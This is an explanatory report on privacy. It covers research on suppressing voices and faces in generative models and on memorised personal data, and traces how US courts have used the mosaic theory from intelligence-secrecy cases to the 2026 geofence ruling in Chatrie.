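The survey is weaker evidence that people object to the combining itself. Conclusions drawn from several sources tend to concern sensitive matters, such as someone's daily routine, and people might have rated them just as badly if they had appeared on a single page. A better test would ask people to rate the same fact, such as a home address, when a stranger reads it on one page and when the stranger pieces it together from several.

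People seem to care a great deal about who receives an inference about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences, and on average they were curious rather than upset. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort fell to 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Discomfort did not depend only on accuracy, since 22 of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong and 15 were right.

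Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with different parties using the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company improving its answers, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on them. The information was the same in each case, so the difference fits Nissenbaum's contextual integrity better than a division between public and private facts. The participants were frequent users who had chosen to confide in a chatbot, and the researchers did not ask how they would feel about a stranger using an AI agent to profile them.

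## Does removing people from the training data remove the capability?

Leaving a person out of the training data would hardly hinder a profiling agent, which gets its facts from the web. Exclusion seems more promising against voice cloning, because a speech model learns to clone voices during training. Kim and colleagues tested this by training Voicebox twice, once with ten speakers and once without them.

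### Retraining without ten voices

The original model learned from LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of audiobook readings by about 7,000 people. Kim and colleagues picked ten readers at random, with about 20 minutes of speech each, and trained a second model from scratch on everyone else. They had both models clone the ten voices from short clips. Average speaker similarity was 0.708 for the original model's clones and 0.687 for the second model's.

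Even the lower score is above the average of 0.66 for real recordings of the same speaker on LibriSpeech. Scores also fell from 0.649 to 0.643 for people who were in neither model's training data, so part of the small drop may be ordinary variation between two training runs.

The ten readers had contributed a little over three of the 50,000 hours, so the model could learn the general skill of voice cloning from everyone else. Removing more people might not help much either. The U-Style model cloned unfamiliar voices well after training on only 227 speakers, so a developer would have to remove nearly everyone to remove the skill.

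*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why one should expect this. Retraining a model without certain data guarantees that those data had no influence on its weights, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the output, because generative models can produce things that were not in their training data. A model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

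### Teaching a model to answer in the wrong voice

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it could not draw on certain data or copy a certain person. Bogen and colleagues distinguish these two goals, calling the first removal and the second suppression. After retraining failed to protect the ten speakers, Kim and colleagues turned to suppression.

Their method relies on the fact that Voicebox can read a text without any clip. It then speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so each attempt sounds like somebody different. Kim and colleagues used these random voices as training targets:

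$$\theta^-(x_f,\,y)\approx\theta(y),\qquad \theta^-(x_r,\,y)\approx\theta(x_r,\,y)$$

Here θ is the original model, θ⁻ is the altered model, *y* is the text, *x*_f is a clip of a protected person, and *x*_r is a clip of anyone else. Given a protected person's clip, the altered model learns to do what the original does with no clip. Training it to apply a fixed disguise instead, such as a higher pitch, would have left a pattern that someone could reverse. About a fifth of the training examples used a protected voice, and the rest were ordinary examples that preserved the model's ability to clone other people.

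This reduced similarity for the ten speakers to 0.169, about the level of two strangers, while similarity for other people fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Listeners' ratings of how much the protected clones sounded like the real person fell from 4.44 out of 5 to 1.28. For people who only sounded like a protected speaker, similarity barely changed, falling from 0.637 to 0.622. The method also worked for one person who was not in the training data, whose score fell from 0.678 to 0.186.

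Retraining a large model is expensive, and Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, suppress a voice without it. Their system, TruS, intervenes while a speech model called F5-TTS is generating. The researchers first averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, over clips from 30 other people. When the model receives a protected person's clip, TruS subtracts this average from the activity that the clip produces. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *s* that represents what is distinctive about the voice. TruS then reduces the activity *h* along that direction:

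$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot s)\,s$$

With α = 1, this would remove the distinctive part exactly. Lee and colleagues set α to 1.2, which overshoots a little. They apply the change only at the layers and steps where the voice differs most from the average, to keep the words clear.

TruS lowered similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. For the second group, the rate of wrong words rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. In a separate test on acted emotional speech, the emotion in the voice barely changed.

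Lee and colleagues give no scores for real pairs of recordings, so it is hard to say whether 0.477 still counts as the same person. In one of their comparisons, a cruder method, also invented by Kim and colleagues, left F5-TTS speaking in more or less random voices, which scored 0.106 for the protected speakers. TruS therefore seems to weaken the likeness without eliminating it.

### Three tests that disagree

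Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Kim and colleagues' main method on F5-TTS. It reduced similarity only to 0.510, compared with 0.169 in the original study, and did more damage to clones of other people's voices. They also say the method cannot protect people outside the training data, but their published results do not test this, and Kim and colleagues had reported protecting such people.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) ran a third test in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*. They adapted the same method to another model, StyleTTS2, and tried it on people both in and outside the training data. Each research team used a different recognition model to score similarity, so scores are comparable only within a study.

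| Study and speech model | People protected | Their clones, before and after | Other people's clones, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Voicebox | 10 in the training data | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Kim and colleagues, Voicebox | 1 outside it | 0.678 → 0.186 | 0.649 → 0.630 |
| Lee and colleagues, F5-TTS | 10 in the training data | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | 1 in the training data | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
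| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | 1 outside it | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | 15 outside it | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.89 → 0.84 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | 100 in the training data | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.79 |

Lee and colleagues appear to be wrong about people outside the training data. On StyleTTS2, protecting one person who wasn't in the data lowered the score to 0.64, close to the 0.61 that a different person's voice received. Protecting someone who was in the data was harder. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had expected this, because models reproduce the voices they trained on more faithfully.

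Lee and colleagues have better support for calling the method weak. It worked very well on Voicebox, where its inventors developed it, and less well on the other two models. These tests can't show whether the difference came from the models' designs or from how the method was tuned. The number of protected people also matters. With 100 protected people, StyleTTS2 cloned them almost as well as it cloned everyone else (0.78 and 0.79), so the method had made cloning worse in general while giving the protected people hardly any additional protection. On Voicebox, Kim and colleagues found that the method worked as well for ten protected speakers as for one, but they did not test it with 100.

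### What it costs to block a voice

All of these methods need a recording of the person they protect. TruS also relies on a stored pool of voice embeddings from everyone who has opted out. People who want no company to have their voice must therefore give each company a sample of it, and they get no protection from companies they have never heard of.

Requests also arrive one at a time, and blocking a new speaker can undo an earlier block. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a team overlapping with the first used the original method on Voicebox to block one speaker, whose similarity score fell from 0.721 to 0.164. When the team then blocked a second speaker, the first speaker's score rose back to 0.612. The training that preserves cloning for everyone else had also restored the first speaker's voice, because nothing in the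 second round taught the model to keep blocking it.

An operator could avoid this by redoing all the blocks together each time, but would then have to keep recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion. Kim, Kang and colleagues call this the data retention paradox. Their solution changes only those weights that matter a lot for the new voice and little for earlier ones. It also removes from every update δ any part that would undo earlier work:

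$$\delta'=\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

The columns of *U* are the main directions in which the weights moved when the operator blocked earlier speakers. The operator can delete the recordings but keeps numbers computed from them. After five requests in a row, every blocked voice scored below 0.2. Clones of other people's voices got worse, falling from 0.649 to 0.557 after three requests. Each request took three and a half hours on two high-end graphics processors, so one such pair could handle about 2,500 a year if the method kept working that long.

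A company that runs its own model could instead use a blocklist to screen clips before they reach the model, but how well this works depends on the accuracy of the speaker recognition. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a standard recognition model at its default threshold and replaced any clip that seemed to match a protected person. This replaced so many other people's clips that their clones scored 0.63, no better than those of the one protected speaker. With a filter that always identified the speaker correctly, other people's clones would have scored 0.87.

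Someone running an open-weight model can leave out a filter or TruS, just as they can remove a consent check. A change to the weights comes with every copy released afterward, but it does not affect copies people downloaded earlier or other companies' models.

The block may not be permanent either. Kim and colleagues tried to undo theirs by further training the model on the ten protected speakers. With 15 minutes of speech from each, the clones' score recovered to 0.735, but the model largely lost its ability to copy anyone else. With one minute each, the attempt failed. They concluded that a person with a short recording could not restore the voice. This is less reassuring given the later finding that the first speaker's voice came back while the model was training only on other people. Ordinary further training by someone with no interest in the protected person might weaken a block in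 the same way, though neither team tested that.

### Blurring faces and erasing names

Developers of image models sometimes blur every face before training. This protects the people in the pictures only if nobody can reverse the blur. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) found that common versions of Gaussian blurring, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, can be reversed well enough to break privacy. Pixelation, which replaces the face with coarse blocks of colour, protected privacy better when the blocks were the right size.

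Networks trained on images with blurred faces also retain some general knowledge of faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) counted the individual units that respond to human faces in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. It found 213 in networks trained on the original photographs and 142 in networks trained on a version with blurred faces. Some units in the second group responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. Detecting a face is much easier than telling two people apart, so this is only weak evidence about whether the networks could recognize individuals.

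Blurring faces in training data seems to reduce picture quality only modestly. In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023), doing this in three training sets worsened a generator's FID, a measure of how far its pictures are from real ones, by 0.3 to 1.8 points.

The image experiment closest to the retraining of Voicebox is about painting styles. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained an image generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out nearly all the pictures that contained art, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. When asked which picture better matched an artist's style, people chose this model's picture over Stable Diffusion's 76% of the time. Stable Diffusion had trained on a great deal of art but was given only the artist's name.

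That comparison gave the new model an advantage, because it had example paintings and Stable Diffusion did not. When Stable Diffusion was also given an example, people preferred the new model only 31.5% of the time, so training on art does help. Still, a few examples supplied later made up for most of what the developers had removed. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style. DreamBooth can learn a face, which is a different kind of target, from a similarly small number of pictures.

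If a model has already learned an actor's face, a developer can try to break the link between the face and the name. Researchers call this concept erasure. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion towards a new target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

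To erase a concept from an image generator, researchers compared the original model's estimates of the noise in an unfinished picture with and without the phrase for that concept. The difference between the estimates shows which way the phrase moves the picture. They then trained an altered model to move it the opposite way, with a chosen strength, so the phrase now steers the picture away from the concept. They erased artistic styles, objects and nudity, and other researchers later did the same with people's names.

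Erasing several people causes the same problem as blocking several voices. *ROVER*, which proposes a remedy, reports that successive erasures conflict in the weights and that the erasure can fail under attack. *Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) leaves the weights unchanged and trains a reusable addition to the user's prompt that changes the faces of named people. The addition also worked on related models, but someone running an open model can leave it out.

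Erasing a name does not stop a model from using photographs that a user supplies, and Grok's users needed only those. HyperDreamBooth, a newer method, works from a single photograph and, according to *Reverse Personalization* (2025), adapts a generator to a new face up to 25 times faster than DreamBooth.

A generator can depict someone by accident. *Coincidental Generation* (2023) considers people who were never in the training data but happen to look like a synthetic portrait. Removal requests could not prevent this, because the training data contains nothing from these people.

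### Stripping personal details from text

Removal is more likely to work on text that a model would otherwise memorise. Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable forms, so a program can find and delete most of them before training. The model can't recite an address it never saw, although someone might guess one from a person's name and employer. These filters don't remove the published writing from which a model learns to recognise an author, so a developer who wanted to prevent that would have to remove the writing itself.

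Removing one person's details can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's messages, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older language model, on the result. Each address occurred exactly once. They prompted the model with 25,000 short, unrelated snippets of web text and recorded which addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test.

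The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. The same snippets stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To check whether this was chance, Borkar and colleagues trained five more copies on the full data, and the models with deletions revealed more new addresses every time.

The newly exposed addresses had been close to memorised from the start. In this test the model always gave its most likely continuation, so it would not output an address if another was likelier. Once the likelier address was removed, the model could output the next one.

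Adding some people's addresses to the training data can also expose other people's. When the model chose at random among likely words, it produced 283 addresses after training on the full set and 57 after training on half of it. The smallest set, a tenth of the total, was part of every larger one, and the model produced its addresses over seven times as often after training on all the others too. This may be because a model that has seen more addresses is more likely to write one.

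Borkar and colleagues found a related effect within a single training run. The model did not reveal some addresses until it had trained on text containing similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, the model revealed 10 of 177 such addresses.

These results favour removing every address before training over deleting them one request at a time. The experiments used fairly small models that had just been fine-tuned on text full of addresses, so the effect could be much weaker in a large commercial model. They also tested only email addresses.

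### Why differential privacy is hard on web data

Filters miss things, and developers would like a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding every detail. Differential privacy offers one. It requires that adding or removing one person's data should barely change the likely result of training:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

*D* and *D′* are training sets that differ only in one person's data, *M* is the training procedure, and *S* is any set of models it might produce. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about that person from the finished model. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise to every update, which makes the model less capable.

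The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* that differential privacy is the only robust way known to prevent memorisation, and that stripping out identifiers only makes leaks less likely. But differential privacy requires the developer to know which data belong to whom, as a company does when it fine-tunes a model on its customers' records. A scrape of the web doesn't show that two usernames belong to the same woman, or that a school newsletter and a colleague's blog post both mention her. Desfontaines considers it impossible to protect people individually in such data.

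Developers can protect each passage of text instead. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, using ε = 2 for every passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google says it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. If a woman's address occurs in only one passage, the factor e^ε is about 7, but if it occurs in ten, the exponent becomes 20 and the factor is nearly 500 million, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. People whose details recur are also the most at risk of having them memorised.

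Even a perfect guarantee would not remove the model's general skills. It would mean only that the model behaved as if it had trained without the woman's data, and Voicebox cloned the ten readers' voices without having trained on their data.

### The three routes compared

Removing someone's data helps mainly with what a model would otherwise have memorised.

| Source of the information | Example | What removing the person's data achieves | What else can limit it |
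|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A generator depicts an actor from the name alone | A lot, if developers find most of the copies before training. Removing only some people's details can expose others'. | Concept erasure, or differential privacy where the developer knows whose data are whose |
| A sample from the user | A speech model copies a voice from a voicemail greeting | Almost nothing. Similarity fell from 0.708 to 0.687. | Blocking the voice, mainly on a company's own servers |
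| A search at run time | An agent compiles a file from web pages | Almost nothing, because the pages stay online | Taking down the pages, or refusals by the company that runs the model |

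## What is the mosaic theory, and what have courts made of it?

The mosaic theory holds that pieces of information can do harm in combination even when each is harmless alone. People who ask a website to take down a page about them usually have to explain what is wrong with it, and often nothing is. The theory lets them argue that the page can do harm when combined with others. American government lawyers developed this argument in the 1970s to keep information from the public, and criminal defendants later used it against the government. In 2026 the government used the same logic in reverse, arguing that a small amount of phone data needed no protection.

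### Keeping government secrets

An early version of the argument appears in a 1972 case about Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who wanted to write about the agency. A federal appeals court upheld an order requiring him to let the CIA check his writing for classified information before publication. The judges thought they were badly placed to decide which details were safe, because a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context.

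The comparison with a mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which they believed had intercepted their international messages. The NSA refused to say whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. One such answer would reveal little, but the government argued that a foreign power could combine many answers to infer what the agency was monitoring. The appeals court agreed and compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". The protesters' claims against the NSA failed because, without an answer, they could not prove that it had intercepted their messages.

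In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted the mosaic argument under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. Two people from the campaign group Public Citizen had asked who carried out MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. At least 80 institutions took part. The CIA named the 59 that agreed to be named, but withheld the other 21 and the names of individual researchers. The Court allowed this, reasoning that a foreign intelligence service might use a university's seemingly harmless name to identify the researcher who had worked there.

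In these cases, agencies argued that a piece of information could do harm when combined with others, but they did not have to show which other pieces an adversary held or how the pieces fitted together. Judges mostly deferred to them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department withheld the names of hundreds of people it had detained, arguing that a full list would help terrorists map the investigation. An appeals court accepted this in 2003. Two years later, the legal scholar David Pozen could find only one court that had rejected a mosaic argument in a freedom-of-information case.

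### Protecting people in government records

In 1989 the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to protect an individual's privacy. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for any criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with help from a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, and normally held each one until the person reached 80. Many of the entries were already public at courthouses or police stations around the country.

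In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, all nine justices agreed that the FBI could refuse. Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. He called the scattered records' condition "practical obscurity", a phrase writers on privacy have used ever since.

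A foreign intelligence service that combined the pieces in *Halkin* would have learned something that no single piece revealed. A rap sheet involves no such inference, since anyone with enough time could gather the public entries one by one. Compiling them only reduces the effort needed to read them all. Stevens was therefore protecting people from their records becoming easier to search, and in 1989 he could assume that searching would remain laborious for anyone without the FBI's files.

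The decision is narrower than its language suggests, because it interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law-enforcement records whose release could invade someone's privacy. The justices also thought that a private citizen's record reveals little about how the government behaves, which is what the Act is meant to expose. They let the FBI withhold its summary, but a reporter could still compile one by visiting individual courthouses.

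Agencies face the same problem when they publish data on their own initiative. In May 2013 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-13-13, which told federal agencies to publish data in open, machine-readable form by default. It also required them to consider the "mosaic effect" before releasing potentially sensitive data, by checking whether the data could identify someone or endanger security when combined with other public information "in any medium and from any source". Congress included a similar concern in the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019.

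Such a check has to catch problems like one that arose in New York City, which the federal instruction did not cover. In 2014 the city's taxi regulator released records of about 173 million trips, with the cabs' licence numbers disguised in a way that was easy to undo. Anthony Tockar, a data scientist, matched the records with press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs and learned where some of them had gone and what they had paid. He could not have learned this from the photographs or the trip records alone.

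The check is difficult because an agency can't know what other people will publish later. A dataset that is safe one year can be used to identify people the next, even if no one has altered it. The budget office acknowledged that the analysis would change with the technology and the other information available.

### Following a suspect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and they usually need a warrant. If their conduct doesn't count as a search, the amendment requires neither a warrant nor a reason. Watching someone drive down a public road is not a search, but in a series of tracking cases, judges had to decide whether enough of this watching could add up to one.

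| Case | What the police collected | For how long | Whether the reasoning was cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Knotts* (1983) | Signals from a radio beeper that helped officers follow a car | One journey of some hours | No, and the Court found no search |
| *United States v. Maynard* (2010) | GPS positions of a car | 28 days, day and night | Yes |
| *United States v. Jones* (2012) | The same GPS positions, on appeal | The same 28 days | Not in the main opinion, but five justices reasoned this way in separate ones |
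| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Phone-company records of a phone's approximate location | 127 days from one company, and an order for seven days from another | Yes |

*Maynard* and *Jones* both concerned Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom investigators suspected of dealing cocaine. They had a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his car, but they attached it a day late and outside the area the warrant covered. The government therefore had to argue that the investigators had not needed a warrant.

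In *Maynard*, Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument. Strangers could have seen each of Jones's trips, but no stranger would have followed all of them for a month, so Jones had never exposed the whole to the public. The whole also revealed more than the separate trips. In Ginsburg's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later gives it a different meaning. Ginsburg compared the month of movements to a rap sheet. He took the name "mosaic theory" from the secrecy cases, including *Halkin*, where the theory had kept surveillance secret from people who suspected they were its targets, and used the theory to restrict surveillance.

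The Supreme Court upheld the result in *Jones*, but its main opinion was based on the police having trespassed on Jones's property by attaching the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, addressed the tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, considered brief tracking on public streets acceptable but thought four weeks was clearly too long for most crimes. He did not say where the limit lay. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had also joined the main opinion, was concerned that even brief tracking could reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations.

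In *Carpenter*, the Court adopted the cumulative reasoning by five votes to four. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained records of the cell sites, or phone masts, that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that phone companies keep such records on everyone. Police can therefore retrace the past movements of someone they did not suspect at the time, which they could not do by following a car.

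The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Roberts declined to apply it because a phone is indispensable in modern life and generates location records without its owner choosing to share them. He left open whether obtaining less than a week of records counts as a search.

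Lower courts then had to decide how much surveillance added up to a search. In 2018 a federal judge in Wisconsin rejected the mosaic argument against a police camera overlooking a suspect's backyard, partly because it recorded only one place. The next year a federal judge in Massachusetts accepted the argument against a camera that had recorded the front of a house for eight months. When the full appeals court heard the Massachusetts case in 2022, its six judges allowed the evidence but split three to three on whether the recording was a search.

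### *Chatrie* and the two-hour search

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled the question about short periods, at least for phone locations. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police could not identify him, but he had appeared to be on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in a chosen area at a chosen time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

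The area was a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google first gave police the locations of 19 users, without names, for the half-hour before and after the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of these users' movements, including those outside the circle. Police then obtained the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential district straight after leaving the credit union.

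On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little because they show no "repeated patterns". This argument turns the mosaic theory around, implying that if only the full record of someone's movements deserves protection, the police may collect a small part of it. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private. She also rejected the idea that a search begins only after police have collected enough data. An officer who opens someone's front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

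Kagan's other reason was that police could pick their two hours, with hindsight, from a record of everywhere a user had been. The record came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on and that logged a phone's position day and night. Kagan thought that being able to choose made the data more useful to police without making the intrusion any smaller. The mosaic in *Chatrie* was therefore the database police could choose from, rather than the data they had collected, as with the month of movements in *Maynard*.

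The number of days was also a poor measure of how much police could learn. The phone-company records in *Carpenter* gave about 101 positions a day, or roughly 700 a week. Location History commonly gave 720 in one day, so a limit of a few days would have let police collect more positions than the week of records that *Carpenter* protected. Location History could also place a phone within about 20 metres, while the records in *Carpenter* placed it somewhere in an area of at least an eighth of a square mile.

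Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government but urged the justices not to base their decision on the short period the data covered.

### Alito's dissent and what remains open

Alito wrote the main dissent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of it. He had argued in *Jones* that a month of tracking intruded on privacy, and he now argued that two hours was too short to do so. These positions are consistent, since both assume that the intrusion comes from accumulation. He also thought it mattered that the circle centred on a bank, where people can't expect privacy. Finally, he argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which a phone can work without and most Google account holders didn't use.

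Kagan answered that the circle also took in a church, and that the second batch of data showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. She added that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Barrett, in a short separate dissent, accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

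Alito's more general objection was that the majority had removed the limits of *Carpenter* without replacing them. He argued that a person's bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches can reveal as much as their location does, yet police can still obtain them without a warrant under the third-party doctrine. Kagan's opinion covers only phone location, and she did not say how courts should treat these other records.

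Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) calls it a "massive victory for digital privacy" that sharply limits the third-party doctrine. Dreeben (2026), in *Unpacking the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision*, considers it a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed the time limit, and thinks Alito's warnings are overblown. Dreeben, a former deputy solicitor general, has the better case on the holding, but the effect on other kinds of data depends on cases that courts have yet to decide. The NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, already sees a strong argument that police conduct a search when they use a "tower dump" to obtain data on every device that connected to certain phone masts over a short period.

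The Supreme Court did not decide whether the search of Chatrie's data was lawful. Police had a warrant, and the justices left the appeals court to decide whether it was specific enough and supported by enough evidence at each stage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled the later stages unlawful because the warrant let officers decide which users to investigate further. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

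Chatrie may lose even if the warrant was invalid, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered while relying on a warrant in good faith. Alito put Chatrie's chances of having the evidence excluded at "virtually zero". The appeals court has since scheduled a new argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Lawfare, a legal commentary site, cautions that calling something a search means only that it has to be reasonable, so the ruling may not restrain police much. The ruling will have little direct effect on Location History, because Google moved that data from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

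If collecting two hours of phone location data is enough to count as a search, judges no longer need to ask how much data adds up to one. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that this may be "the practical end" of the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law. This is plausible for phone locations but less so for information that people expose in public, such as their movements past street cameras. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because officers there had followed a car on public roads, and she did not overrule it. A defendant who objects to months of recordings from public places would still have to argue that the recordings deserve protection together even though each one alone does not.

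### Three claims that share the name

People who argue about the mosaic theory are often discussing different claims. One is the factual, testable claim that someone who combines pieces of information can infer things that no single piece reveals. Sweeney confirmed it for hospital records and voter lists, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it with an agent that worked out a volunteer's weekly commute from posts about cafés and restaurants.

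However, an inference need not harm anyone. In American finance, "mosaic theory" refers to a legal way to research shares. An analyst may combine public facts with minor inside details to predict a company's results, as long as no detail is both secret and important enough to influence investors.

A separate claim is that the combination can hurt someone even if the pieces do not. *Reporters Committee* shows that this can be true without any new inference, because a complete list of a man's old arrests can damage him just by being easy to find. Anyone who makes this claim also has to say who is harmed. In *Halkin* and *Sims* it was the state, and in *Maynard* it was the person under surveillance. The judges in these cases relied on plausible accounts of harm and did not measure it. Volunteers' reactions to the dossiers written by Paleka and colleagues' agent are a first step toward measuring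 it, though they record what people feared rather than what happened to them.

"Mosaic theory" also refers to a legal rule about who may collect, combine or release information. Someone can accept that combining information is revealing and harmful but still doubt that judges should make the rule. Alito, for example, wrote in *Jones* that legislatures were better placed than courts to draw detailed lines. Conversely, a rule can restrict collection before information accumulates, as *Chatrie* does for phone locations.

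None of this law would stop a stalker from compiling a file on a woman from public web pages, or a company from selling one. *Sims* and *Reporters Committee* concern what federal agencies may withhold, and M-13-13 concerned what they may publish. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and private parties acting on its behalf.

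## What do critics say against the mosaic theory, and how do its defenders reply?

Most critics of the mosaic theory accept that combined pieces of information can reveal more than the same pieces do separately. Some object to the legal rules based on this fact, others say the harm has not been documented, and others dispute that the amount of information is what matters.

Judge David Sentelle attacked the logic of the theory itself in his dissent when the appeals court in Washington declined to rehear *Maynard*, the case about 28 days of GPS tracking. Lawfare quotes his argument that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

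Information does not add up like this. Suppose one list matches patient numbers with diagnoses and another matches patient numbers with names. Neither list links a diagnosis to a name, but the two together do so for every patient. If *D* is one named patient's diagnosis, *A* and *B* are the lists, and everyone already knows how common each diagnosis is, then:

$$I(D;A)=0,\qquad I(D;B)=0,\qquad I(D;A,B)=H(D)$$

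Here *I* is the number of bits that a source provides about the diagnosis, and *H*(*D*) is the number needed to know it for certain. Two sources that separately provide no information about the diagnosis can therefore determine it together. Sentelle could answer that he was adding up legal expectations, not bits. Against that, the majority in *Maynard* argued that a driver can still expect privacy in a month of trips as a whole, because no stranger watches all of them.

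### Where to draw the line

The best-known objection is that nobody can say how much information is too much. In a simple version of the theory given by Tokson (2020) in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, police might need a warrant to track a car for three months but not for three minutes. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, asks about the periods in between. Courts traditionally examine police conduct one step at a time, so they consider an officer putting a key in a lock separately from the officer opening the door. If no single step is a search, there has been no search. A court that adds steps together has to decide how to count them, and Kerr uses examples to show how hard that is.

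| What the police do | Possible ways to count it |
|---|---|
| Set a GPS tracker to work for one hour a day over 28 days | 28 days, or 28 hours |
| Set it to record one position a month, at midnight | A month of tracking, or a single observation |
| Track a car for five days, and for three more a few years later | Eight days, or two short periods |
| Use GPS for six days, phone-mast records for three and officers on foot for one | Ten days, or six |
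| Track a car for five days in a state investigation and five in a federal one | Ten days, or two periods of five |

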